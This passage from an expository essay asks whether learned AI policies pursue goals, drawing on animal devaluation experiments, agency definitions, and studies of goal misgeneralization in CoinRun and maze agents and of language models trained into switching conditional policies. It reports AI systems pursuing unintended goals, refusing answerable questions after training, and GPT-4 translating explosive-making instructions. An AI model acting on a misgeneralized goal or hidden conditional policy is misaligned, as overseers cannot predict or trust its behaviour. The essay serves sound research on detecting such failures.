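|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. Both have the same goal, and nobody could tell them apart using any record of their past decisions and results.

According to the theorems, observers can sometimes rule out a decision, especially if the new conditions were already common in the data. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if observers know only that some feature of the environment will change, and not how, they can't rule out any decision, however much data they have.

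This assumes that observers can see the utility the AI maximizes. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own idea of health, different from the measurement its designers use. If observers don't know how the two are related, they can't use past behaviour to narrow down what the AI will prefer in the new environment. If they know that the two usually agree, they can narrow it down somewhat, but less than if they could see the utility itself.

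Bellot and colleagues say that an AI "intends" to be fair if, in its own world model, a person's expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this intention, and that no behaviour can show that the AI is even close to having it. Behaviour does, however, put some limits on how much harm the AI expects its decisions to cause.

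These limits apply whatever is going on inside the AI, because the world model is only a mathematical description that fits its behaviour. A system that plans may contain a real model that determines what it will do next, and an investigator could look for it. If the system instead follows a stored rule, there may be nothing inside it that corresponds to either of the two models. In that case, the rule itself determines what the system does when the new patients arrive, and there is no more reason to say that the system believed one model all along than the other.

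## Must the policy change its behaviour when the outcome changes?

Watching a system often isn't enough to tell whether it is trying to get the results it gets. Animal psychologists faced this problem long before neural policies existed. A hungry rat that presses a lever and receives food may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the movement because food has followed that movement before. Both explanations predict the same pressing until something about the food changes.

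Psychologists define goal-directed action by how it responds when its outcome changes. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it responds both to changes in how it causes its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. Researchers usually call an action that doesn't respond to these changes a habit. The definition doesn't mention search, so we can ask about an amortized policy's goals without first establishing how the policy works.

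The two explanations of the rat go back to Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, but that the animal learns nothing about the reward. Tolman held that the animal learns which outcome an action produces. As Drummond and Niv (2024) point out, Tolman's theory implies that a rat should press less when it has eaten its fill of the food, and should stop if pressing no longer produces food.

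### Rats that had gone off their pellets

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this with what is now called a devaluation test:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type that came regardless of what they did.
2. One group then acquired an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group acquired an aversion to the free food.
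3. Both groups returned to the lever, which now produced nothing, and the experimenters compared how much they pressed.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) gave rats an aversion to the sucrose pellets they earned, by pairing the pellets with illness caused by an injection of lithium chloride. In one experiment the rats met the pellets and a second food on separate days, and in another the two foods alternated within each session. In both experiments, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the control group.

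A rat that has recently been ill might do less of everything, so the control rats had an aversion of comparable strength, but to a different food. The lever produced no pellets during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty, which Thorndike's theory could explain. Without pellets, the difference between the groups had to come from what the rats already knew about the lever and the food. The test therefore put the rats in roughly the position of a frozen policy.

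A rat may also need to find out that the food has changed. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after they had drunk a sugar solution. The rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the solution again before the test. Robert Rescorla then found a reduction even without a second taste. To try to explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get the solution. After a single illness, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, a second taste reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

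The same animal can therefore pass the test with one action and fail it with another, even though both lead to the same drink. Failing doesn't prove that an action has no goal, since information about the change may not have reached whatever controls that action. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers will mistake people's goal-directed actions for habits if the experiment doesn't devalue the outcome properly.

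### A tree and a cache

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* connected this distinction to reinforcement learning by assigning goal-directed action to a model-based system, the "tree", and habits to a model-free one, the "cache". As *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* explains, the tree gradually builds a model of the task and uses it to find the best sequence of steps. The cache stores only the reward expected from each action in a given situation, without recording where the action leads. It therefore needs less computation but adapts more slowly.

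This explains the devaluation results. If the rat's tree system represents that pressing leads to pellets and that pellets now disgust the rat, the value it assigns to pressing drops at once. The cache stores a value for pressing that was built up from earlier meals and has no link to pellets. That value will fall only after the rat has pressed and found the outcome worse than expected.

The tree and the cache both estimate what each action is worth and how uncertain that estimate is, and the one with the less uncertain estimate controls behaviour. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* points out that this will be the tree early in learning, when the cache has little experience to draw on, and that the cache can take over later. Animals fit this pattern at least in part. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training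 pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes' access to that flavour than after filling up on another.

The mapping doesn't carry over directly to artificial networks, because it concerns systems that store values in a particular way, and a network can learn to do something else. So although most amortized policies come from model-free training, they aren't necessarily sets of habits.

### The reward moves to cell 1

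Suppose the reward in the five-cell corridor moves from cell 5 to cell 1. A planner that is told about the move calculates the values again:

| Starting cell | Go left | Go right first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The stored rule still goes right, reaches cell 5 and keeps pushing against the end wall, while the other system now goes left everywhere. The two systems tied in the previous tests, which relied on prediction, but the devaluation test distinguishes them after one move.

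A policy that also receives the reward's position as an input could look up its move in a table. With five possible positions for the reward and four other cells for the agent, the table needs 20 entries, each of which is "left" or "right". If the reward moves to cell 1, this policy turns left too. It passes the test without comparing options or predicting where a move would lead. The table could even be replaced with a single rule that works in a corridor of any length: go left if the reward's cell number is lower than the agent's, and otherwise go right.

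The table passes only for the changes it covers, though. If someone rewires the controls so that "left" moves the agent right, a planner given this information swaps its commands, but the table sends the agent the wrong way. The table therefore responds to a change in the value of an outcome but not to a change in what its actions cause, the other half of the psychologists' definition. Adding an input for the state of the wiring would fix that and double the table to 40 entries. If each of the five cells could be good, bad or neutral, there would be 3⁵ = 243 arrangements and, with five places for the agent, 1,215 entries. A planner could handle all of these with the same procedure.

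Passing one devaluation test is little evidence of whether a policy searches. Passing many varied tests makes a lookup table less plausible, but a compact formula may still produce the same behaviour. Passing does show that information about the outcome affects the policy's choice, which rules out a fixed rule such as "always go right".

### A frozen network that learns

Some policies with frozen weights can detect a change themselves. The evidence comes from the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed this task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) to distinguish the influence of tree search on choices from that of cached values.

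In rough outline, a player in the task chooses between two options, A and B. Option A usually leads to room X and occasionally to room Y, while B usually leads to Y and occasionally to X. Each room sometimes gives a reward, and the chances change over time. A cache and a planner respond differently when the player chooses A, happens to land in Y and gets a reward. The cache raises its value for A, because A came before the reward. The planner raises its value for Y and switches to B, which leads to Y more often. If A leads to Y one time in five and B four times in five, and only Y gives a reward of 1, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8. The human players in the 2011 experiment showed both influences.

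Wang and colleagues (2018) gave this kind of task to a recurrent network. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that slow model-free training adjusted the network's weights over many related tasks. Once the weights were fixed, the network could still learn a new task of the same kind quickly, because its changing activations had come to implement a second, faster learning procedure. Its choices on the two-step task looked model-based.

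An earlier paper on the method, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), reports the same surprising result on a version of the task modified to make model-based control more worthwhile. When the researchers stopped giving the network rewards as an input, its performance dropped to chance. Rewards were no longer changing the weights, but the policy still needed them as information about the world, much as the rats needed to taste the sugar solution again.

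The paper presents the model-based interpretation as what standard practice in neuroscience would conclude. That qualification is worth keeping, because a player could produce the same pattern with a short memorized rule: after a win, repeat the choice if it led to the usual room, and switch if it didn't. This rule requires memory of the last trip, but no search. The result does undermine the inference that model-free training produces only habits, since a training method that never plans can produce a policy that passes psychologists' behavioural test for planning with its weights frozen throughout.

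Animals may divide learning in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes 2023 work on a task in which the rewarded option changes. Learning across sessions depended on changes to the connections between neurons in part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on those neurons' ongoing activity.

### Would it adapt if its actions had other effects?

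Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned the idea behind these experiments into a definition in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

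Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only with probability p, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left the rest of the time. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The two terms cover going right when the cheese is there, and slipping left when the cheese is there. The mouse should respond to a change in either p or q:

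| Conditions | Choose right | Choose left |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left (p = 0.75, q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25, q = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Moving the cheese changes the value of being in a square, and changing the ice changes what the mouse's choices cause, so the table covers both halves of the criterion from animal learning. If a further experiment makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it is, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice. This shows that it wanted to be in the right-hand square only as a means of getting cheese.

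As with the rats, the mouse has to be able to notice the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the grid repeatedly under the new conditions until its behaviour settles. The experimenters would learn nothing from a secret change on a single trial, because even a perfect planner couldn't respond to it.

An awkward consequence of this requirement is that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, although the training system as a whole is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a heater that someone modifies so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the modification would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A learned policy is frozen, so it generally won't adapt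 to a change in what its actions do, but retraining would produce a different policy.

In the corridor, "always go right" fails when the reward moves to cell 1, but running the training algorithm again will soon produce "always go left". Kenton and colleagues think that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires considering the process that created the agent, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

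The phrase "in general" allows for policies like Wang's recurrent network, which can adapt within the range of tasks it has learned. The 20-entry table is harder to classify. If we count the reward's position as something the policy observes, its rule never changes, since the same table covers every case. If we leave the position out and consider only what the agent does in cell 3, its behaviour changes from right to left when the reward moves. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

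It can be hard to say which part of a training system has the goal. In a common arrangement called actor-critic, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor selects actions. Kenton and colleagues describe the critic as optimizing the accuracy of its estimates and the actor as optimizing the critic's score for its action. On this description, neither aims directly at the reward, but together they influence the world to get more of it. A diagram that doesn't show the actor as an agent leads to the mistaken conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. Christiano had raised this problem with them privately in 2019.

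If we include the training process, we are also talking about the goal of the whole system rather than the policy's own goal. The whole system adapts in ways that raise the reward, so its objective is the base objective, which Christiano refused to equate with an AI's motives. Once developers have released a policy and have no plans to retrain it, the training process that would have adapted is no longer running.

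### Outcomes that would change the choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a related definition, by which an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have served it just as well, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

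The definition separates intended outcomes from side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were guaranteed the money without it, but he still would if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ some policy it could have followed instead, and Y a set of outcomes. Leaving out some detail about which circumstances the guarantee covers, the condition is

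$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U \mid Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its action. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y came about regardless. Y must also contain nothing unnecessary. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and none of these alone would be enough. All three have to be in Y before keeping her money becomes as attractive as giving it away. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, can be left out.

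This definition depends on what the agent believes. For systems whose beliefs nobody can inspect, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when someone fixes that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree under strong conditions. The system must act optimally after every possible intervention, and it must prefer one policy to another only when the first is strictly better. Without the second condition, a planner that no longer had any reason to go right might still do so out of indifference, and the test would miss its intention.

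The researchers applied the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. One agent continued to the end even when a coin was directly in front of it, so they concluded that getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it could get a coin nearby. Both agents' weights were fixed during the test, so a frozen policy can count as intending an outcome, provided it sees the relevant change.

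Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4, describing the changed circumstances in its prompt. When asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the question added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence revealed what the text was about. Telling a system that an outcome is already settled also gives it other information, so its behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to that outcome.

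### Gear changes and wrong turns

A commuter who walks home by habit is still trying to get home, even though failing to adapt has so far counted against having a goal. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, describe a similar case in driving. Learners plan each manoeuvre, whereas experienced drivers change gear automatically. Experienced drivers still change gear on purpose, as part of trying to get somewhere. In the philosophy of action, an action can be intentional without prior deliberation.

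Many of these cases are better described as skill than as habit in the psychologists' sense. A pianist has no time to compare ways of striking the next key, but she can still play more quietly when the conductor asks. Her playing changes with what she is trying to achieve, just as the 20-entry table's output changes with the reward's position. Skilled action of this sort passes a devaluation test without search at the moment of action, so it is a good objection to the view that trying requires search, but not to the test itself.

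Real habits are the harder case. A driver who sets out for the shops on a Saturday may take the turning for the office out of habit. Nobody would say that he was trying to get to the office, though on Monday the same turn is part of trying to get to work. The difference is that on Saturday he has another destination in mind and will soon notice that he is going the wrong way. A habit seems to get its goal from a person who has one and can correct the habit, and there is no such person in the case of "always go right".

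Some psychologists doubt that the boundary is this sharp. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* calls the usual dichotomy too simple and proposes asking whether an action depends more on desired outcomes or on its context. Supposedly automatic responses can also depend on an outcome's value. *Motivational control of habits* describes an experiment where symbols associated with a currency made people respond faster for it. After they heard that the currency had lost its value in a crash, its symbol no longer had this effect. In a similar experiment with lemonade that researchers had made taste bad, the effect disappeared only if people were going to drink the lemonade straight away. If human habits are usually this responsive, the fact that we readily say people "try" by habit tells us little about a policy that can't respond to such changes at all.

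### Does a habit inherit its goal from training?

We could also look for the habit's goal in the learning that produced it. The agent goes right in the corridor because going right led to reward. That explanation is true, and it refers to an outcome.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, which systems meet if they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Networks trained to match correct answers (supervised learning) meet these criteria just as well as networks trained by reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they lead to, and it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained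 by supervised learning are not.

A corridor policy trained by reinforcement would then be an agent, although it neither searches nor passes a devaluation test. A network cloned from an expert apparently would not be, even if it had the same weights, because on Butlin's view agency depends partly on history. This distinction matters less to anyone predicting what a policy will do next, since two networks with the same weights will do the same thing in every situation.

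*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a much higher standard, on which the essential property of an agent is the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to represent what would happen if it acted differently. The corridor rule clearly fails this standard. The Sokoban network has a good claim to meet it, because its learned connections encode where a box would end up after a push. One could also combine the two standards by crediting systems like the corridor rule with minimal agency and reserving "acting for reasons" for systems that use a model to look ahead.

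The idea that a habit inherits its goal from training is harder to defend when the habit persists after the animal stops wanting the outcome. Suppose a rat has pressed a lever for sucrose so often that pressing has become a habit, and it keeps pressing after it acquires an aversion to sucrose. If the habit inherited its goal from training, the rat is trying to get food that it would refuse to eat. It seems more accurate to say that the rat presses because pressing once got it something it wanted. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar distinction when they said that a bottle cap has a purpose but no goal.

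Inheritance also gives the wrong result for Barnett's key-collector, which was rewarded in training for opening chests. If its goal came from its training, it would still be trying to open chests when it gathered keys that open nothing. Christiano's definition would then treat its behaviour as a failure of competence, like an assistant's honest mistake. But the agent goes straight to the keys, and teaching it more about chests wouldn't help unless that also changed what it pursues.

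## What does behaviour outside the training conditions reveal?

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a version of Barnett's key-collector, previously a thought experiment. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode going after the keys in the corner of the screen, where the game displays what the player is carrying, and left a chest unopened.

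This did not show in the agent's training score. Keys were scarce in the training mazes, so collecting as many as possible was a good way to open chests. As in the maze where every door was red, more than one goal led to high reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that in such cases, the goal a network ends up with depends partly on chance, such as its random initial weights, as well as on inductive biases.

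Testing an agent in new conditions can distinguish between two goals if the goals call for different actions there and the agent is still competent enough to act on one of them. Shah and colleagues include both requirements in their definition of goal misgeneralization. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require the system to represent a goal or want anything.

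### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments use CoinRun, the game in which Ward and colleagues tested what agents intend. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it. The player has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Hitting an obstacle ends the level. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them.

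Langosco and colleagues trained feedforward networks on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it is trying to get it, because an agent that crosses whole levels will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at staying alive, since it didn't seek out the coin and continued rightward after passing it. Langosco and colleagues had made a similar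 comparison with an invisible coin, and their agents also did somewhat better than an agent that ignored the coin.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training on CoinRun prevented the failure. Preventing such failures isn't easy in general, because a developer has to know which feature to vary, and many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing.

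### A wrong goal or a habit of moving right?

We can describe the CoinRun agent as competently pursuing the wrong goal, the end of the level. We can also describe it as having a habit of moving right and some skill at jumping over things, without pursuing any destination. Both descriptions predict that it will run past a coin in the middle of a level.

In one test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. A habit of going right explains this well, but so does a goal of getting as far right as possible, and the two are hard to tell apart in this game.

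The same test also examined the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Kenton and colleagues describe an actor as optimizing the critic's score. That may be true during training, but here the actor moved away from the place the critic rated highest. So we can't identify a frozen policy's goal from the critic that trained it.

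Other changes to the level would separate the two readings better:

| Change to the level | Goal of reaching the right-hand end | Habit of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| A new dead end, so that the only route first leads back to the left | Turns back and goes round | Keeps pushing to the right |
| Something throws the agent back to the left | Sets off again | Sets off again |
| Something carries the agent past the end | Comes back | Goes on to the right |
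| A visible lift at the left carries players to the end | Takes the lift, if it can tell where the lift goes | Walks past it |

Moving the agent back to the left doesn't help distinguish a goal from a habit of moving right, because the habit applies everywhere, though it would expose a policy that had only memorized a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a small grid, using Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices. A policy that had memorized one path to the goal, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, had a 7 percent probability of being an agent. The probability was more than 99.9 percent for a policy that always went to the goal's old location. They didn't do the calculation for CoinRun because it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

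The lift tests whether the agent can succeed by untrained means, and failure would be harder to interpret than success. A feedforward network has no memory, so it can't try the lift once, see where it goes and use it next time. It could succeed only if the screen gave it enough information. Success would be impressive evidence of a goal, since training never rewarded taking lifts, but an agent that failed might just not know what a lift is. A dead end is a fairer test because turning back needs only moves the agent already has, although an agent that had never needed to turn back might still be bad at it.

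Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to a detour test. They trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner, taking a different path in each new maze. A habit of moving up and right can't explain this, because the path to a corner of a maze often leads away from it for a while. The agent's behaviour meets Jonathan Bennett's requirement that a goal unite behaviours that no single mechanism explains, so the case that the agent learned a wrong goal is much stronger here than in CoinRun.

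None of these results shows that the agents searched. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

### Following the wrong guide

In Shah and colleagues' running example, an agent moves around a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit several coloured spheres in a certain order, which it doesn't know at the start. It gets a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative reward for reaching a wrong one, and it receives its past reward as an input. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, though it might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

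The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, collecting negative rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, because a random agent rarely reaches enough spheres to lose much. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, where it lost little reward and its behaviour revealed nothing about its goal.

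Shah and colleagues found this unintended failure in an agent that other researchers had built to study learning by imitation. Training had rewarded the agent only for reaching the right spheres, not for following its partner as such.

As with Barnett's lunar lander, we could say either that the agent had the wrong goal (to follow its partner) or that it had the right goal and a false belief (that its partner knew the way). The negative rewards count against the second reading, because a person who wanted to visit the spheres in order would soon stop trusting a partner who kept leading them wrong. But the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to learn to doubt it after a bad result. Wang's recurrent network did use its rewards to change its choices, because its training tasks required this. Whether a frozen policy can correct a mistake therefore depends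 partly on whether it had to correct that kind of mistake in training.

### Two policies in one network

All these experiments assume that the policy has at most one goal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, July 2026) describes language models designed to have more than one.

The researchers took a small language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, and some easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question came in two versions, identical except that one began with the label "Distribution: A" and the other with "Distribution: B". They wrote example answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the reverse. Each begins by giving their name. The researchers trained the model to imitate 1,500 of these answers, half from each character. Afterwards it answered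 as each character about half the time, whatever the label.

The next stage was reinforcement learning on questions labelled A. The model got a reward for a correct answer, and the reward took no account of the name it gave. It soon answered as Alice every time:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as Alice | About 50% | About 100% |
| Correct on questions labelled A | 40% | 63% |
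| Correct on questions labelled B | 40% | 0% |

Training on label B instead had the opposite effect, so training on either version destroyed performance on the other. The model hadn't lost the ability to answer, since the questions were the same in both versions.

A simple model explains the result. Suppose that a policy π is a mixture of fixed policies πᵢ, each with a weight wᵢ, and that training can change only the weights:

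$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the ηᵢ are numbers that training adjusts. If rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns in training and J is the average for the whole mixture, then gradient ascent changes each number at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-J)$$

A policy gains weight when its reward is above the average, J, and loses weight when its reward is below it. With equal weights, and rewards of 0.6 for Alice and 0 for Bob on label A, J is 0.3, so Alice's number rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks toward zero. The formula does not depend on what the policies do outside training.

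The effect also appeared with twenty policies, each of which answered questions with three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. In another experiment, each policy answered questions labelled up to a certain year and refused later ones, and the model mostly refused anything after 2024. Training on 2025 questions made it answer those, and further training on 2026 questions made it answer those too, but it still refused every question labelled 2027. An observer who saw it adapt to each new year might well have expected it to answer the 2027 questions.

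After training on label A, someone who saw the model respond only to questions labelled A would say it was trying to answer correctly, and someone who saw it respond only to questions labelled B would say it was trying not to answer. A single goal that covers both has to include the label, as in "answer if the label is A, and refuse if it is B". This goal predicts the behaviour perfectly, but it is the kind of objective with special cases that Barnett thought would eventually become empty. Alternatively, we can attribute a goal to each policy and treat the network as switching between them.

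Before reinforcement learning, the second description is clearly better. No single goal predicts whether the model will answer a given question, but the first few words of its response do. When the researchers started the response with "I am Bob", the model refused questions labelled A, and when they started it with "I am Alice", it answered them. The name continues to affect whether the model answers or refuses for the rest of the response.

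The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such mixtures. The researchers put the policies into the model themselves, and the labels and names made them unusually easy to separate. The result also held for three other language models, for two genuinely different sets of questions, and largely for policies that reasoned in English and Chinese instead of giving names. But Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to make the set-up more natural in all these ways at once, and they present the experiment as proof that such failures are possible, not as a model of how they usually arise.

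### Does an amortized policy stay close to its past behaviour?

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge predicts that a direct optimizer with enough computing time can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas an amortized policy should stay close to it. He expects an amortized policy to be "much safer overall", with fewer sudden jumps in ability. If its training data contained little that was dangerous, a more powerful network would just imitate that data more accurately, and the main risk would be that it generalizes wrongly.

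The CoinRun agents fit this prediction, since they behaved in the new levels as they had in the old ones. The agent that followed the anti-expert fits it too, but it did worse than chance because it followed its partner just as it had in training. An amortized policy's past behaviour is a good guide to what it will do, but whether the result will be safe depends on how the new environment differs from the training environment.

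The conditional policies also make it unclear what counts as past behaviour. Reinforcement learning on label A rewarded only correct answers, yet it made the model refuse every question labelled B. A developer who had seen only that stage of training could not have explained the refusals, which resemble past behaviour only because the earlier stage had included refusals. A large language model's training data include a great deal of what people have written, so staying close to that data rules out much less than staying close to what the model did in its latest round of training.

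Learned search is a more direct challenge. Millidge thought a powerful direct optimizer would have difficulty forming in a network with a fixed number of layers and no recurrence, but the Sokoban network is recurrent and did learn to compare routes. It still failed on boards much larger than those it had trained on, so a network that has learned to search may generalize much less than a planner with the same goal.

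The limit on layers matters less for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because Millidge also points out that an optimizer could form across many passes. The prediction is most plausible for a policy that chooses each action in a single pass, like the CoinRun agents, and least plausible for a model that can write thousands of words comparing plans.

### Systematic errors and random ones

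The CoinRun agents failed consistently, so it makes sense to ask what they were trying to achieve. If a system failed differently each time, we would have little reason to attribute a wrong goal to it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure is more typical of language models, and whether the answer changes as models become more capable.

They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

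$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Both are summed over all the tasks. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

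For programming tasks, each result was a list of which automatic tests the model's code had passed. With a pass worth 1 and a failure worth 0, the measure works out as follows for a single test:

| How often the code passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90 percent of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

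For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again.

For multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers used a version of the measure suited to probabilities:

$$\text{Error}=D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

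D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's output in one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average over attempts. The first term corresponds to bias and the second to variance.

The tests, from the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since surpassed. The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half were more incoherent than the shorter half, but about equally accurate.

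Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance without changing the bias, as expected from theory, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

In an experiment on optimization, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. They describe this as trying to train a mesa-optimizer, but they didn't look for a search inside the networks. The experiment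 is also a good example of amortization, since each network learned to produce the algorithm's next step from the current position.

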